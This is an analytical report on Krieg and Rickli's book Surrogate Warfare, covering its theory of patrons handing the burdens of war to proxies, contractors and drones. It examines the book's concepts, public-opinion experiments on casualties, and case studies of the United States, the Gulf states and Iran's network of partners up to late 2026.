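# Surrogate Warfare by Andreas Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli: the argument and its cases

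## The book's argument and its types of surrogate

Surrogate warfare is the practice of passing the burden of fighting to a substitute. A government that arms a foreign rebel group, hires a military company or sends drones keeps its own soldiers out of danger and often avoids public debate about the war at home. The party that passes on the burden is the patron, and whoever or whatever bears it is the surrogate. In *Surrogate Warfare*, Krieg and Rickli (2019) argue that states and armed groups increasingly fight this way, and that this is changing the relationship between war and the societies that wage it. When the book appeared, Krieg was an assistant professor at the School of Security Studies at King's College London, and Rickli was head of global risk and resilience at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

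### What the term covers

The publisher's summary of the book defines surrogate warfare as a patron handing over strategic, operational or tactical burdens, wholly or partly, to human or machine substitutes to keep the costs of war down. Krieg (2016), in *Externalizing the burden of war*, an earlier article on American policy in the Middle East, specifies that these are costs to the patron's taxpayers, policy-makers and military. Krieg traces the word "surrogate" to the Latin *surrogare*, to elect as a substitute, and says that surrogates substitute for the patron's own ground forces. Krieg counts even piloted aircraft as technological surrogates, although the pilot serves in the patron's military, because the aircraft does from above some of what infantry would otherwise have to do on the ground.

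The older and narrower term is proxy war. Rauta (2021), in *Framers, founders, and reformers*, a history of research on proxy war, traces most later work to a definition that the political scientist Karl Deutsch gave in 1964. In Deutsch's account, two foreign powers fight each other on the soil of a third country, disguise the fight as that country's internal quarrel, and use its people and territory for their own ends. Krieg's article broadens this definition. The patron may be a non-state actor, such as an insurgent movement, and the surrogate may be a company, another state or a machine. Krieg uses "proxy" for a force that replaces the patron's whole military effort and takes its orders. A surrogate may replace only the infantry, and it may cooperate with the patron as an equal or hardly coordinate with it at all.

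This difference has since narrowed. According to Rauta, scholars of proxy war now largely agree that the outside supporter may be a state or a non-state actor, so Krieg's contrast works better against the Cold War definition than against current research. Surrogate warfare remains distinctive for its inclusion of machines and its looser ties. Rickli also emphasises technology in GCSP's *Surrogate warfare and the transformation of war in the 2020s* (2021), where he distinguishes surrogate warfare from proxy war on the grounds that technology has become a surrogate in its own right.

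### An old practice and a new relation

The book opens with three episodes, ranging from the battle of Kadesh, which Krieg and Rickli date to 1294 BC, to Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Ramses II of Egypt reached Kadesh, on the Orontes in today's Syria, with only his vanguard. Hittite chariots surrounded his camp while two major parts of the Egyptian army were still on the march. Mercenaries from Canaan, the N'rn, helped him hold out until reinforcements arrived the next day. Ramses never took Kadesh, but he got home alive with his standing as a commander secure.

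The other early case is Francis Drake's capture of a Spanish treasure ship off the Pacific coast of South America on 1 March 1579. The cargo, mostly silver with some gold and jewels, weighed more than twenty-six tons, and Drake came home with spoils worth half the English Crown's ordinary annual revenue. In the book's account, Drake sailed with a letter of marque, a royal licence to rob enemy shipping, while Elizabeth I was trying to reconcile with Spain through diplomacy. Drake gave the queen naval reach she otherwise lacked, and she could disown him.

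Krieg and Rickli say that surrogate warfare is as old as war. What they claim is new concerns the people behind the soldier, and they base this claim on a reading of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* still frames much military theory. In their reading, modern war rests on a trinity of society, state and soldier. The state sends citizens to fight, society supplies and mourns them, and in return it receives security as a common good. (In *On War*, the trinity is passion, chance and reason, which Clausewitz links mainly to the people, the army and the government, so Krieg and Rickli's version is a common simplification.) Williams (2020), in a review of the book also titled *Surrogate Warfare*, explains that surrogates move many of the most serious burdens of war outside this trinity. Krieg and Rickli call the result neotrinitarian war.

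The book's terminology is not entirely consistent. Krieg and Rickli titled their second chapter "Context of Neotrinitarian War", but a sentence from the book quoted by Rauta (2019), in *Towards a typology of non-state actors in 'hybrid warfare'*, describes surrogate warfare as a "nontrinitarian socio-political phenomenon". The difference matters because "neotrinitarian" suggests that the old bond has only taken in new members, while "nontrinitarian" suggests that it has dissolved.

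In *Surrogate War and the Illusion of State-Centrism*, a December 2016 preview of the book, Krieg names four changes that have loosened the bond. War is now globalized, because people, money and ideas cross borders so easily that a conflict anywhere may affect anyone, and no single authority can contain it. It is privatized, since armed groups compete with governments for authority and many states in the developing world lost their monopoly of violence long ago. It is securitized, meaning that governments act on risks which they and their publics define subjectively. No threat since the Cold War has been as easy to identify as the enemy was then. Finally, war is mediatized. Audiences at home and abroad watch it unfold, cameras record every mishap, and a single mishap can make a government lose its legitimacy.

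Together these changes create a dilemma for governments. The public wants protection from a danger it cannot see, so doing nothing may be worse for a leader than overreacting, but the same public will not accept many deaths in return for that protection. A surrogate lets the government act while asking very little of society. Krieg adds that the fear of casualties is mostly Western, so the dilemma should be less acute in Moscow or Tehran, and other motives have to explain more of the use of surrogates there.

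Society also loses a check on its rulers' power to wage war. Krieg told the journalist Robert (2021), in *Surrogate warfare*, that surrogates permit a return to "cabinet warfare", the wars that eighteenth-century princes fought as they saw fit. Wars that needed public money and citizens' lives were limited because the citizens who supplied them could object.

There is decent evidence that state support for rebels has grown. Karlén, Rauta and colleagues (2021), in *Forum*, a collective survey of research on states that fight through armed groups, cite an estimate that almost two-thirds of all rebel groups active since the Second World War have drawn on resources from outside states, and a further study which found that the likelihood of such aid has risen considerably. A break with a trinitarian past is harder to establish, because Krieg's own article lists surrogates from the centuries in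 which national armies dominated. They include the Spanish guerrillas who harried Napoleon's supply lines for Wellington, and the 800 local paramilitaries who, with twelve political officers and 100 British soldiers, could control ten million people for the British Empire. Citizen armies and surrogates evidently coexisted for a long time. The defensible version of the claim is probably that the change is one of proportion, with surrogates moving from a marginal role in war to a central one.

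### What moves a patron

Krieg's 2016 article gives five factors to explain the choice to use surrogates. The book's publisher refers more generally to "sociopolitical drivers", so this report attributes the five factors to the article.

Urgency is the leader's sense of how immediate a crisis is. It has a self-interested part, the threat to vital national interests, and an altruistic part, the suffering that an intervention might relieve.

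Krieg sets urgency against cost, meaning the financial, human and political costs that the leader expects. The political cost depends on public opinion and can in principle be negative, since some wars are popular, but Krieg thinks Western publics oppose military action more often than not. When the expected cost of sending troops exceeds the urgency of the crisis, but the leader still wants to influence the outcome, a surrogate offers a way to do so. Krieg treats this mismatch between cost and urgency as the characteristic modern motive for using surrogates, at least for Western powers, and built the list to explain Barack Obama's preference for limited involvement in the Middle East.

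Capability is what the patron has to fight with. Krieg compares the supply of the patron's own troops with the supply of technology that could do their work, borrowing from economics the idea of substituting capital for labour. A rich state with a small army and a large procurement budget will readily pay for a human or mechanical surrogate.

Deniability is the patron's ability to disown what the surrogate does. Krieg argues that it has become easier to obtain because so many non-state actors now fight across borders that outside involvement is hard to identify.

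The last factor is local legitimacy. Foreign troops look like invaders to the local population even when they come to help, while fighters from that society look less so or not at all. In an insurgency fought among civilians, this difference may decide whether an operation works.

The list has no weights or thresholds, so it explains decisions better than it predicts them, but it also shows how motives have shifted. Urgency was very high at Kadesh, where the pharaoh's life was at stake, and Ramses used mercenaries because he needed the men. Elizabeth wanted capability and deniability. Neither ruler fits the modern pattern, in which a government has enough soldiers but prefers not to risk them.

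### Types of surrogate

The cases can be sorted by four questions, which come from the book's definition, Krieg's article and the 2016 preview. The answers don't exclude one another, so a single patron may use several kinds of surrogate in the same war.

| Question | Possible answers | Kadesh auxiliaries | Francis Drake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the surrogate? | Human or machine | Human | Human |
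| Which burden does it carry? | Strategic, operational or tactical | Operational | Operational |
| How much does it replace? | All of the patron's force, or a part | A part | All |
| How close is the tie? | Direct, indirect or coincidental | Direct | Indirect |

The burden a surrogate carries depends on the level of war. Strategy concerns the aims of a whole war, operations the campaigns that serve those aims, and tactics the single fight. Krieg's preview matches a kind of human surrogate to each level: the strategic proxy, the operational auxiliary and the tactical force multiplier. In one strategic case from the book, sixth-century Rome was too weak to fight Persia's Arab allies, the Lakhmids, with its own troops, so it relied on the Ghassanids of the Levant. Cretan archers and Balearic slingers, who sold special skills to ancient empires, are operational auxiliaries. Krieg and Rickli also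 class the Kadesh mercenaries and Drake as operational surrogates, but add that their effects were strategic. A surrogate's task at one level can therefore have results at another, which is much of the attraction for the patron.

The mercenaries at Kadesh supplemented an Egyptian army that was also fighting, and they marched with it, so their tie to Egypt was direct. Drake was the entire English effort in the Pacific, so he was a full substitute for a royal fleet. His licence made his tie to the queen explicit, but she could not direct a ship on the other side of the world, so "indirect" seems the better word. The merchant cities of Renaissance Italy hired *condottieri*, commercial captains with private armies, as full substitutes for soldiers they could not raise, under contracts that made the tie direct.

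A coincidental surrogate is harder to classify. Krieg's example, from the interview with Robert, is a citizen of a Western country who spreads a conspiracy theory that came from Russia. This person is not a Russian agent and may never know where the story began, yet serves the patron's purpose. Williams describes the extreme case as piggybacking, in which a state merely benefits from what an independent actor does anyway. If surrogate warfare means that a patron hands something over, the Russian example fits because somebody planted the story, but pure piggybacking does not because the state hands over nothing. The term would be more precise if it excluded pure piggybacking.

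### The price in control

A patron's central difficulty is that it loses control as it hands over more of the burden. Krieg writes in his article that surrogates are autonomous actors who always have their own agenda, and that patrons have very few means of direct control or oversight. He told Robert that surrogates also cannot deliver absolute victory. They are much better suited to a patron that wants to disrupt an adversary or gain influence than to one that wants to take territory and rebuild it.

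Before the book appeared, political scientists already studied this problem through principal-agent theory, which examines what happens when a principal engages an agent who has aims of its own and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. Idean Salehyan applied the theory to rebel groups in 2010 and restates the bargain in the forum by Karlén and colleagues. The state saves lives and equipment, avoids condemnation, and gains a partner with local knowledge and popular standing. But it gives up some control over its foreign policy, especially when it cannot screen the rebels beforehand or punish them afterwards. The rebels give up some independence in exchange for resources.

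Salehyan's theory is close to Krieg and Rickli's control trade-off but applies to fewer relationships. He reserves "delegation" for a hierarchy in which the rebels adapt their goals to the patron's, and treats cooperation between independent parties as an alliance. Krieg and Rickli count both as surrogacy. The theory is therefore most useful for the middle of their range and explains little about coincidental surrogates, with whom the patron has made no bargain that it could enforce.

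A patron may also choose to control its surrogate less closely. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl (2021), in *Indirect Governance at War*, show why with two African cases. Rwanda closely supervised the rebels it backed in Congo and got military results, but its involvement was so visible that most local people saw the group as an instrument of occupation. Sudan only sent weapons to rebels in South Sudan, so it could deny involvement and the rebels could recruit on local grievances. However, the rebels also used the weapons against rival ethnic groups, which Sudan had not wanted.

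To see how states in general choose, the two researchers used records of state support for foreign rebels from 1975 to 2009, which covered 391 pairs of sponsor and rebel group and 1,502 yearly observations. They coded a year as "delegation" if the sponsor provided troops, training, refuge on its territory or access to its military bases, since each of these gives it a way to watch and punish the rebels. They coded it as "orchestration" if the sponsor sent only weapons, supplies, money or intelligence, because a sponsor cannot take back a rifle it has given away. The sponsor delegated throughout in 218 pairs and orchestrated throughout in 133, and only 40 pairs changed.

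Their main statistical model covers 762 of the yearly observations, up to 2000. Ethnic ties between sponsor and rebels raised the predicted probability of hands-off support by 12.6 percentage points, presumably because shared aims make supervision less necessary. Each additional rebel group in the same conflict added 1.4 points, because a sponsor with alternatives can threaten to switch groups. A long-standing rivalry with the target government lowered the probability by 8.4 points, though this effect was statistically weak in some versions of the model. Sponsors with larger military budgets were more likely to give hands-off support, by almost 40 points across the full range of budgets, whereas principal-agent theory attributes loose control to sponsors too weak to supervise more closely. That estimate is imprecise, and the effect of additional rebel groups was no longer statistically significant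 when the researchers repeated the analysis with another dataset.

The study partly supports and partly undercuts Krieg and Rickli's argument. More than half of the sponsors kept hands-on means of control for as long as their support lasted, so "very few means" of control is too pessimistic as a general statement about rebels. However, the coding records only the means of control, and rebels may ignore a sponsor's trainers on the ground. The finding on powerful states fits their argument rather well. If strong sponsors accept loose control more readily than weak ones, then they choose to give up some control in exchange for deniability and local legitimacy, two of Krieg's five factors. The data do not cover contractors, machines or non-state patrons.

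### The quarrel over labels

Scholars of proxy war have objected more to the name "surrogate warfare" than to the trade-off. Biegon, Rauta and Watts (2021), in *Remote warfare*, list it alongside grey zone, hybrid, liquid, post-heroic, proxy and vicarious warfare, and describe a field in "terminological and conceptual turmoil". They worry that these terms are redundant, and that because each has a slightly different meaning and its own literature, researchers who study much the same events stop reading one another. In a shorter essay, *Remote Warfare* (2021), they describe analytical silos but grant that a new concept can reveal something the old vocabulary missed. Karlén and colleagues take a milder view, describing the field as compartmentalised rather than fragmented, with the divisions mostly in which works researchers cite.

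The word "surrogate" itself can confuse readers, because Krieg and Rickli use it more broadly than Rauta does. Rauta's 2019 typology divides the irregular forces in the Ukrainian conflict into four kinds. The militias that helped Russian troops seize Crimea were auxiliaries, the separatists in the south-east were proxies, and the Wagner Group's mercenaries were affiliated forces. Rauta uses "surrogates" only for armed groups that fight for the embattled state itself, such as the volunteer battalions that Ukraine raised in 2014. Krieg and Rickli would call all four kinds surrogates.

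Rauta sorts forces by whether they supplement regular troops or replace them, and by whether they fight alongside those troops or separately. These distinctions matter because a militia that marches beside regular troops poses different problems from one that fights alone for a distant sponsor. A broad term like "surrogate" can hide them but need not, and they come close to two of the four questions in the table above. Krieg and Rickli's broader approach lets them consider all of the patron's options together. A government that has ruled out infantry can turn to a militia, a contractor, an allied state or a drone, and it compares them by lives lost, expense, lost votes and how much blame it would face. A study of only armed groups or only drones would leave out part of that comparison.

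## How the United States and the Gulf states fight through others

Barack Obama became president in 2009 with American troops fighting in both Iraq and Afghanistan. In his 2016 article, Krieg writes that two million Americans served in those wars, 6,000 died, 40,000 came home wounded, and the wars cost more than $1.5 trillion. He argues that Obama kept most of his predecessors' aims in the Middle East but changed the means. Washington had used surrogates before, as when the CIA armed and trained a force for a coup in Guatemala in the 1950s. Krieg thinks surrogates became Washington's principal way of securing American interests abroad for the first time under Obama. The claim fits the Middle East better than Obama's presidency as a whole, since he also raised the American force in Afghanistan to about 100,000 troops.

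### Obama's reasons

The United States had little urgent reason to send troops to the Middle East. The Arab uprisings of 2011 made the region a higher American priority again, but Krieg sees no vital American interest at stake until 2014, when the jihadist group Islamic State overran much of Iraq and Syria. Even then, most of the analysts and officers he cites doubted that the group threatened the United States itself, except through lone attackers. The suffering in Syria, Iraq and Yemen did not create enough public pressure to justify a deployment either.

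By contrast, a ground intervention in any of the three countries would have been expensive, and the administration feared the political effect of soldiers' bodies coming home. Krieg considers this imbalance the most important of Obama's motives.

Changes in military capability also pushed the United States towards fighting through surrogates. Troop numbers were falling while spending on procurement and research rose. Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, promised to protect or even increase investment in special forces, unmanned systems and cyber capabilities as the overall budget shrank.

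Working through Qatar gave the United States only fairly weak deniability. In Libya in 2011, Qatar armed rebels in possible breach of the UN resolution under which the coalition was intervening. Washington tacitly approved but did not want to be seen arming them itself. In Syria, it feared opposition at home to open support for the rebels and again let Qatar take the visible role. Krieg concedes that none of this was covert. The administration could still say that it was not directly involved, and few people looked closely enough to object.

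The last factor, local legitimacy, has some evidence behind it. *Blowback or overblown?*, based on a survey of Iraqis during the campaign against Islamic State, found that respondents uniformly opposed foreign combat troops, even from a popular patron like Iran. They accepted foreign air power and trainers if these helped an effective partner such as the Iraqi Security Forces, but not if they helped the Kurdish Peshmerga, whom Washington chose as one of its surrogates but respondents saw as outsiders. So a surrogate brings legitimacy only where the population regards it as its own.

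### From loose ties to close ones

The loosest arrangement was in Iraq, where American aircraft bombed Islamic State in 2014 and 2015 while Shia militias and their advisers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards fought it on the ground. American officials insisted that the two efforts were not integrated. Iran took no orders from Washington, so it was not a "proxy" by Krieg's own definition, although he calls it one here. "Coincidental surrogate" is the better term. It also fits the United States, because American aircraft were doing work that Iran would otherwise have had to do or leave undone.

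The United States has used Gulf states as surrogates while they acted as patrons to other forces, which put Washington two steps away from the men doing the fighting. In Libya, the United States supplied the coalition with key air capabilities and let Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) train and equip the rebels on the ground. In Syria, Gulf states had been training and equipping rebels since 2012, and Krieg adds in his preview of the book that they gave Washington a channel to Islamist groups in the north. When a Saudi-led coalition intervened in Yemen in 2015, the United States contributed only logistics and intelligence.

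The United States dealt directly with a third group of surrogates. American personnel trained and equipped units of the Free Syrian Army, the loose alliance of rebels against Bashar al-Assad, and special forces trained the Peshmerga in northern Iraq. Later the United States put more of its support behind the Syrian Democratic Forces and the mostly Kurdish militia at their core, which became its closest surrogate in Syria. Turkey, a NATO ally of the United States, considers that militia an enemy and an offshoot of the PKK, the Kurdish movement it has fought for decades.

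Armed drones are the closest surrogates because they have no agenda of their own. The United States used them in Iraq, Syria, Libya, Yemen and Somalia, sometimes to cover special forces but more often alone. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe how the programme grew. Early strikes required positive identification of the target as a militant. From 2008, George W. Bush also allowed strikes on people who merely behaved like militants, for example by travelling in an armed convoy. Obama then greatly increased the number of strikes, and Congress hardly objected under either president.

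### What delegation cost

Andrew Mumford, a scholar of proxy war, described it as a low-risk alternative to intervention. Krieg disagrees and lists five kinds of harm it causes.

Washington lost control in Libya, Syria and Yemen because its Gulf partners, though they shared its broad objectives, often disagreed with it about how to reach them, and because the rebels had their own domestic goals.

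American pilots had no direct communication with the militias in Iraq, and in Libya an early lack of coordination between aircraft and rebels hindered a quick victory.

Surrogates can also prolong a war. Krieg reports that Syrian opposition leaders diverted American aid to build their own patronage. The Shia militias worsened the conflict in Iraq, and Washington gradually sent more troops there, which the policy was meant to avoid.

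Washington controlled its drones, but Krieg argues that strikes endangering civilians in Yemen and Pakistan turned people against the United States, widened support for the insurgents and weakened governments that were already failing. Walsh and Schulzke review similar arguments and consider it unclear whether they are correct.

Finally, Krieg thinks surrogate warfare hurt America's reputation. Israel and the Gulf monarchies doubted that America would still protect them, and abuses by militias and rebels damaged its moral standing. He even says surrogate warfare "fatally damaged" America's claim to be a superpower.

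The first three harms are well illustrated, but Krieg never compares them with the harm an invasion would have caused, a comparison that a president choosing between the two would want. He also wrote before the campaign against Islamic State was over. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in 2017, and the Syrian Democratic Forces captured the group's last piece of territory in March 2019, both with American air support. These victories are a serious counterexample to Krieg's later view that surrogates are poorly suited to taking ground, though they required partners that wanted the same territory and years of close American support.

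### Does the public really refuse casualties?

Krieg explains Obama's policy by the political damage that casualties could do, yet he is sceptical that the public is really so sensitive to them. Sensitivity to casualties, he writes, is essentially what elites believe about the public, and the public cannot be blamed for decisions made on that belief. He cites one poll from February 2015 that found a majority for ground troops against Islamic State, and another from that May that found voters unenthusiastic about the idea. Americans have certainly backed ground wars at the outset. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey 2025) reports that 88 per cent approved of military action in Afghanistan after ground troops went in, and that 72 per cent supported the Iraq war when it began in March 2003.

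Survey experiments can isolate how the choice of weapon affects public support. Walsh and Schulzke had respondents read a mock news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen, randomly varying whether the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, the odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. In a second sample of 1,202 people recruited online, they were about 36 per cent lower. Support for piloted aircraft was statistically indistinguishable from support for drones, presumably because Americans are used to seeing their pilots come home. Respondents expected more American casualties in the paratrooper attack, but no difference in success or civilian deaths, so the risk to soldiers probably explains the gap. The gap is modest, however, and in a companion experiment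 a high risk of civilian deaths and the chance of success both mattered more than the choice between drones and troops.

Even this modest effect may be overstated. A leader may choose drones because a place is dangerous, so a reader told that drones were used may draw conclusions about the war as well as the weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which the weather appeared to dictate the choice between drones and ground troops, and the difference in support disappeared. Walsh worked on both projects, so he was in effect correcting his own earlier result.

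Europeans respond much like Americans. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, presented the Yemen story to 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Drones raised average support from 3.77 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale, an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Much of the increase came from Polish respondents, and the German sample showed no significant difference. Reminding respondents that drones put no soldiers at risk added almost nothing to support, but reminding them that drones often kill civilians cut it by more than a point.

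Casualties matter far more when the numbers are large. Dill and Schubiger (2021), in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, asked 3,000 Americans to choose between strategies for a war against an invented country. Respondents were 32.5 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy with 200,000 American military casualties than one with 200. Doubling the chance of victory from 40 to 80 per cent made them only 13 points more likely to choose a strategy. They gave 20,000 American casualties about the same weight as three million foreign civilian casualties.

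These results are compatible. A president gains little public support by sending drones instead of paratroopers on a single raid, but may gain a great deal by avoiding a long ground war. Krieg's verdict therefore fits small operations well but is overstated for big wars. The experiments also measure support before any soldier has died. Support for the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq was considerable at first and fell later, so leaders who fear casualties may be thinking about support years into a war rather than at its start.

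In another experiment on whether drones tempt the public into unnecessary wars, Walsh and Schulzke described a plan for American forces to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. They told half the respondents that alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis or flying in more Iraqi troops, were likely to work. This lowered support for American action by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, whether the plan involved drones, aircraft or ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not make people indifferent to other options. But the alternatives were themselves a form of surrogate warfare, so the drop in support even for drone strikes suggests that human surrogates may have more popular appeal than machines.

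### Has the United States returned to direct force?

The United States has also fought directly, in the ordinary sense of the word. In November 2025, the Reagan Foundation (2025) asked Americans about their military's recent use of force against suspected drug traffickers in Latin America and the Caribbean and its airstrike on Iran's nuclear facilities. A month earlier, the Institute for Global Affairs' *Reckless Peacemaker* (2025) had noted American forces gathering off Venezuela. In January 2026, American troops entered Caracas and seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Washington did not rely on a local militia in any of these operations, and Donald Trump claimed them openly.

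In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' July 2025 survey, *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively*, respondents preferred to keep troops for defending allies and American territory. Defense Priorities, a think tank that argues for restraint, describes support for overseas deployments as consistently low since the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan in *What does the U.S. public think about sending troops to foreign wars?* (2025).

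Krieg's definition counts even piloted aircraft as surrogates for infantry, so by that standard the strikes on Iran and on the traffickers are still surrogate warfare, and only the raid on Caracas clearly is not. This is a weakness, because the definition doesn't distinguish a government that disowns a war from one that boasts of it, as long as both spare their infantry. The main change since Obama is that the United States cares less about discretion. At least in these cases, it is still reluctant to send a large army to occupy a country.

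### The Gulf monarchies as patrons

The Gulf states also fight through others, but they disagree about whom to support. In the 2016 preview, Krieg writes that Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and dominant emirate, feared political Islam, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar saw Islamist movements as useful. Those two governments backed the Free Syrian Army and more extreme Islamist groups.

The UAE is the most ambitious of these patrons. It joined the war in Yemen in 2015 with its own ground troops, and that September a single missile killed more than fifty of them. It increasingly relied on southern Yemeni forces that it trained, armed and paid, and in 2019 it withdrew most of its soldiers. The same year, southern separatists with Emirati backing drove Yemen's recognised government out of Aden, although the coalition had entered the war to restore that government. In December 2025 the separatists advanced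 across the east of the country. This brought the UAE into open conflict with its main ally, Saudi Arabia, which bombed what it called an Emirati arms shipment at the port of Mukalla. The UAE then announced that it would withdraw its remaining forces.

The coalition in Yemen also used Sudanese fighters, many of them from the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias of Darfur. The RSF went to war with Sudan's army in April 2023. In January 2024 a UN panel of experts reported credible evidence that Emirati weapons were reaching the group through eastern Chad. In May 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them. That October the RSF captured El Fasher and killed large numbers of civilians there.

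The UAE denies arming the RSF and says its flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid. Sudan accused the UAE of complicity in genocide before the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in May 2025 without deciding whether the accusation was true. The court found that it lacked jurisdiction because the UAE had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that ruled out such suits. The evidence that the UAE supplied weapons is strong, but it does not establish that Abu Dhabi directs what the RSF does with them, and a patron that sends only arms has little means of restraining the force it supplies.

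Roussinos (2021), in a review of the book, quotes Krieg and Rickli's view that the main reason both liberal and illiberal states use surrogates is the need "to remove military action from society's checks and balances". This explanation fits the UAE poorly, because its rulers face no competitive national election and no parliament can stop a war. They still face some domestic consequences, since the country has only about a million citizens and introduced conscription for men in 2014, so fifty deaths affect a good part of society, but they could have kept fighting in Yemen without anyone's permission.

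Capability explains more of the UAE's reliance on surrogates, since the country closely fits Krieg's general description of a rich state with a small army. Urgency helps explain why the UAE intervenes at all, because Abu Dhabi fears Islamists. Local legitimacy mattered much more in southern Yemen, where the separatists had a real following, than in Sudan.

Abu Dhabi also uses surrogates so that it can deny its role to allies, foreign courts and the governments that sell it weapons, whereas Obama's officials wanted distance from a war because of American voters. In his interview with Robert, Krieg said that leaders outside the West also avoid major combat operations, because open war between states now meets international disapproval. He also called the UAE an important case of information surrogacy, pointing to its influence on French debates about Islam and the Arab world through academics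 and journalists. Because the UAE has invested in its reputation in Western capitals, it has much to lose from an acknowledged role in Sudan.

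## How Iran and Russia use surrogates, and when they fight directly

Iran is the only country with its own chapter in the book, "Iran's externalization of strategic defense through surrogate warfare". Williams outlines the chapter's argument in his review. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps is a military force, separate from the regular army, that protects Iran's revolutionary system. The Corps and its branch for operations abroad, the Quds Force, have set up, trained and armed groups in other countries, so that Iran's front lines lie outside Iran and hostile states have to deal with those groups first. Williams reports that Krieg and Rickli regard Iran as the most extensive and effective innovator in surrogate warfare.

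### Why the book calls it grand strategy

Iran makes surrogates part of its grand strategy, a state's long-term plan for using all its means, in peace and war, to survive and reach its main aims. It keeps its partners for decades, even in peacetime, whereas most patrons take on a surrogate for a particular job, as Washington did when it needed ground troops against Islamic State. Iran's partners work at the strategic, operational and tactical levels of war. At the strategic level, Hezbollah's rockets in Lebanon threatened Israel with retaliation. Militias of Iraqi and Afghan recruits fought in Bashar al-Assad's campaigns in Syria, and Hezbollah's Arabic-speaking commanders trained many of Iran's other partners.

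New America's *Soleimani Ascendant* dates the Quds Force to the first years of Iran's war with Iraq, which began in September 1980. The force operated across the battle lines and recruited Iraqis, and ideology was at best a secondary motive then. Daragahi (2026), in *‘Axis of Resistance’*, traces the network to the two groups that the Guards founded in the 1980s, Hezbollah and Iraq's Badr Brigades. Later members were Hamas and Islamic Jihad in the Palestinian territories, the Houthis in Yemen, and the many Iraqi militias that formed after the American invasion of 2003.

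Of Krieg's five factors, capability probably best explains Iran's use of surrogates. Iran has no modern air force, and sanctions make it hard to buy one. It also has few friends, which Reisinezhad (2026), in *The rise and decline of Iran's Forward Defense Strategy*, calls "strategic loneliness" and considers lasting. Armed groups cost less than an air force. Daragahi cites a US State Department estimate that Iran spends over $1 billion a year on all of them, though Iran publishes no figures.

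### How far each partner depends on Tehran

Hezbollah is the surrogate that depends most on Iran. It accepts the religious authority of Iran's supreme leader, and in 2016 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said publicly that its budget and weapons came from Iran. One of its fighters described the Islamic Republic to Daragahi as "the mother".

The Iraqi government also pays the wages of most of the Iraqi militias, because they belong to the Popular Mobilisation Forces, which Iraqi law has treated as part of the state's armed forces since 2016. The militias hold seats in parliament, and Daragahi reports accusations that they run front companies, launder money and smuggle.

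The Houthis are the most independent of the three. Their movement grew out of the grievances of Zaydi Shia in northern Yemen, and American officials said in 2015 that the Houthis had captured the capital, Sanaa, against Iranian advice. Iranian missile and drone technology has since made them far more dangerous, but they ruled territory and raised taxes before they had much of that technology. In Salehyan's terms, Iran's relationship with Hezbollah comes close to delegation, while its relationship with the Houthis is closer to an alliance.

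The Century Foundation's *Down but Not Out* says that Iran still coordinates the groups' activity and aid "within limits", and that their commitment to a common ideology varies.

### From October 2023 to the end of 2026

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. American intelligence later indicated that the attack had surprised senior Iranian officials. Hezbollah and the Houthis then began firing at Israel, and Iran openly praised them. Al Majalla's *Two's a crowd* calls this praise a watershed because it led Israel to drop forty years of "deterrence and containment" and attack its enemies pre-emptively.

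Israel went to war against Hamas in Gaza in October 2023 and killed its political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, in July 2024. That September Israel detonated thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought for its members, and then killed Nasrallah and much of the group's leadership. *The 2006 Origins of Israel’s Multidomain* (2026), from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, puts the number of fighters killed in three years at over 5,000 from Hezbollah and 29,000 from Hamas. Syrian rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and Iran lost its land route to Lebanon.

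Meanwhile the two patrons, Israel and Iran, had begun to fight each other directly, exchanging strikes twice in 2024. In June 2025 they fought a twelve-day war in which American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Hezbollah did not join the war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

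Iran's surrogates did fight in this war. Hezbollah resumed its war with Israel in March, and Israel occupied southern Lebanon. Iraqi militias attacked American outposts and Saudi energy facilities. In September the Houthis tightened their hold on the Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, and bombed Saudi oil facilities.

According to Ynet's *Iran mobilizes proxies to make Trump’s war costly without triggering direct escalation* (2026), Iranian officials say that the Quds Force coordinated these groups to disrupt shipping and raise the price of oil. But officials have reason to exaggerate their control, and the Houthis were also fighting their own war against Yemen's Saudi-backed government. Stephen N R observes in *From Iraq to Yemen* that Iran now leans on the Houthis and the Iraqi militias because Hezbollah and Hamas are weaker. Tehran has less command over the Houthis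 and these militias than over Hezbollah and Hamas.

Iran has also begun to fight on a surrogate's behalf. On 7 June 2026, it struck Israel directly in response to Israeli attacks on Lebanon, according to IRAM Center's *Iran's New Hezbollah Dilemma*. A surrogate is supposed to bear the burden of war in its patron's place, but Iran risked retaliation against its own territory to protect Hezbollah. In early December, the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wanted an interim agreement with Washington to include an end to the war in Lebanon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*.

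Both partners were under strain by then. Critical Threats' *Iran Update, December 1, 2026* (2026) describes Iran's leaders as preoccupied with an economy damaged by the war, sanctions and an American naval blockade. On the same day, Hezbollah brought thousands of supporters onto the streets because the Lebanese government had decided to take legal action against the group's smuggling.

### Did forward defence fail, or did it buy time?

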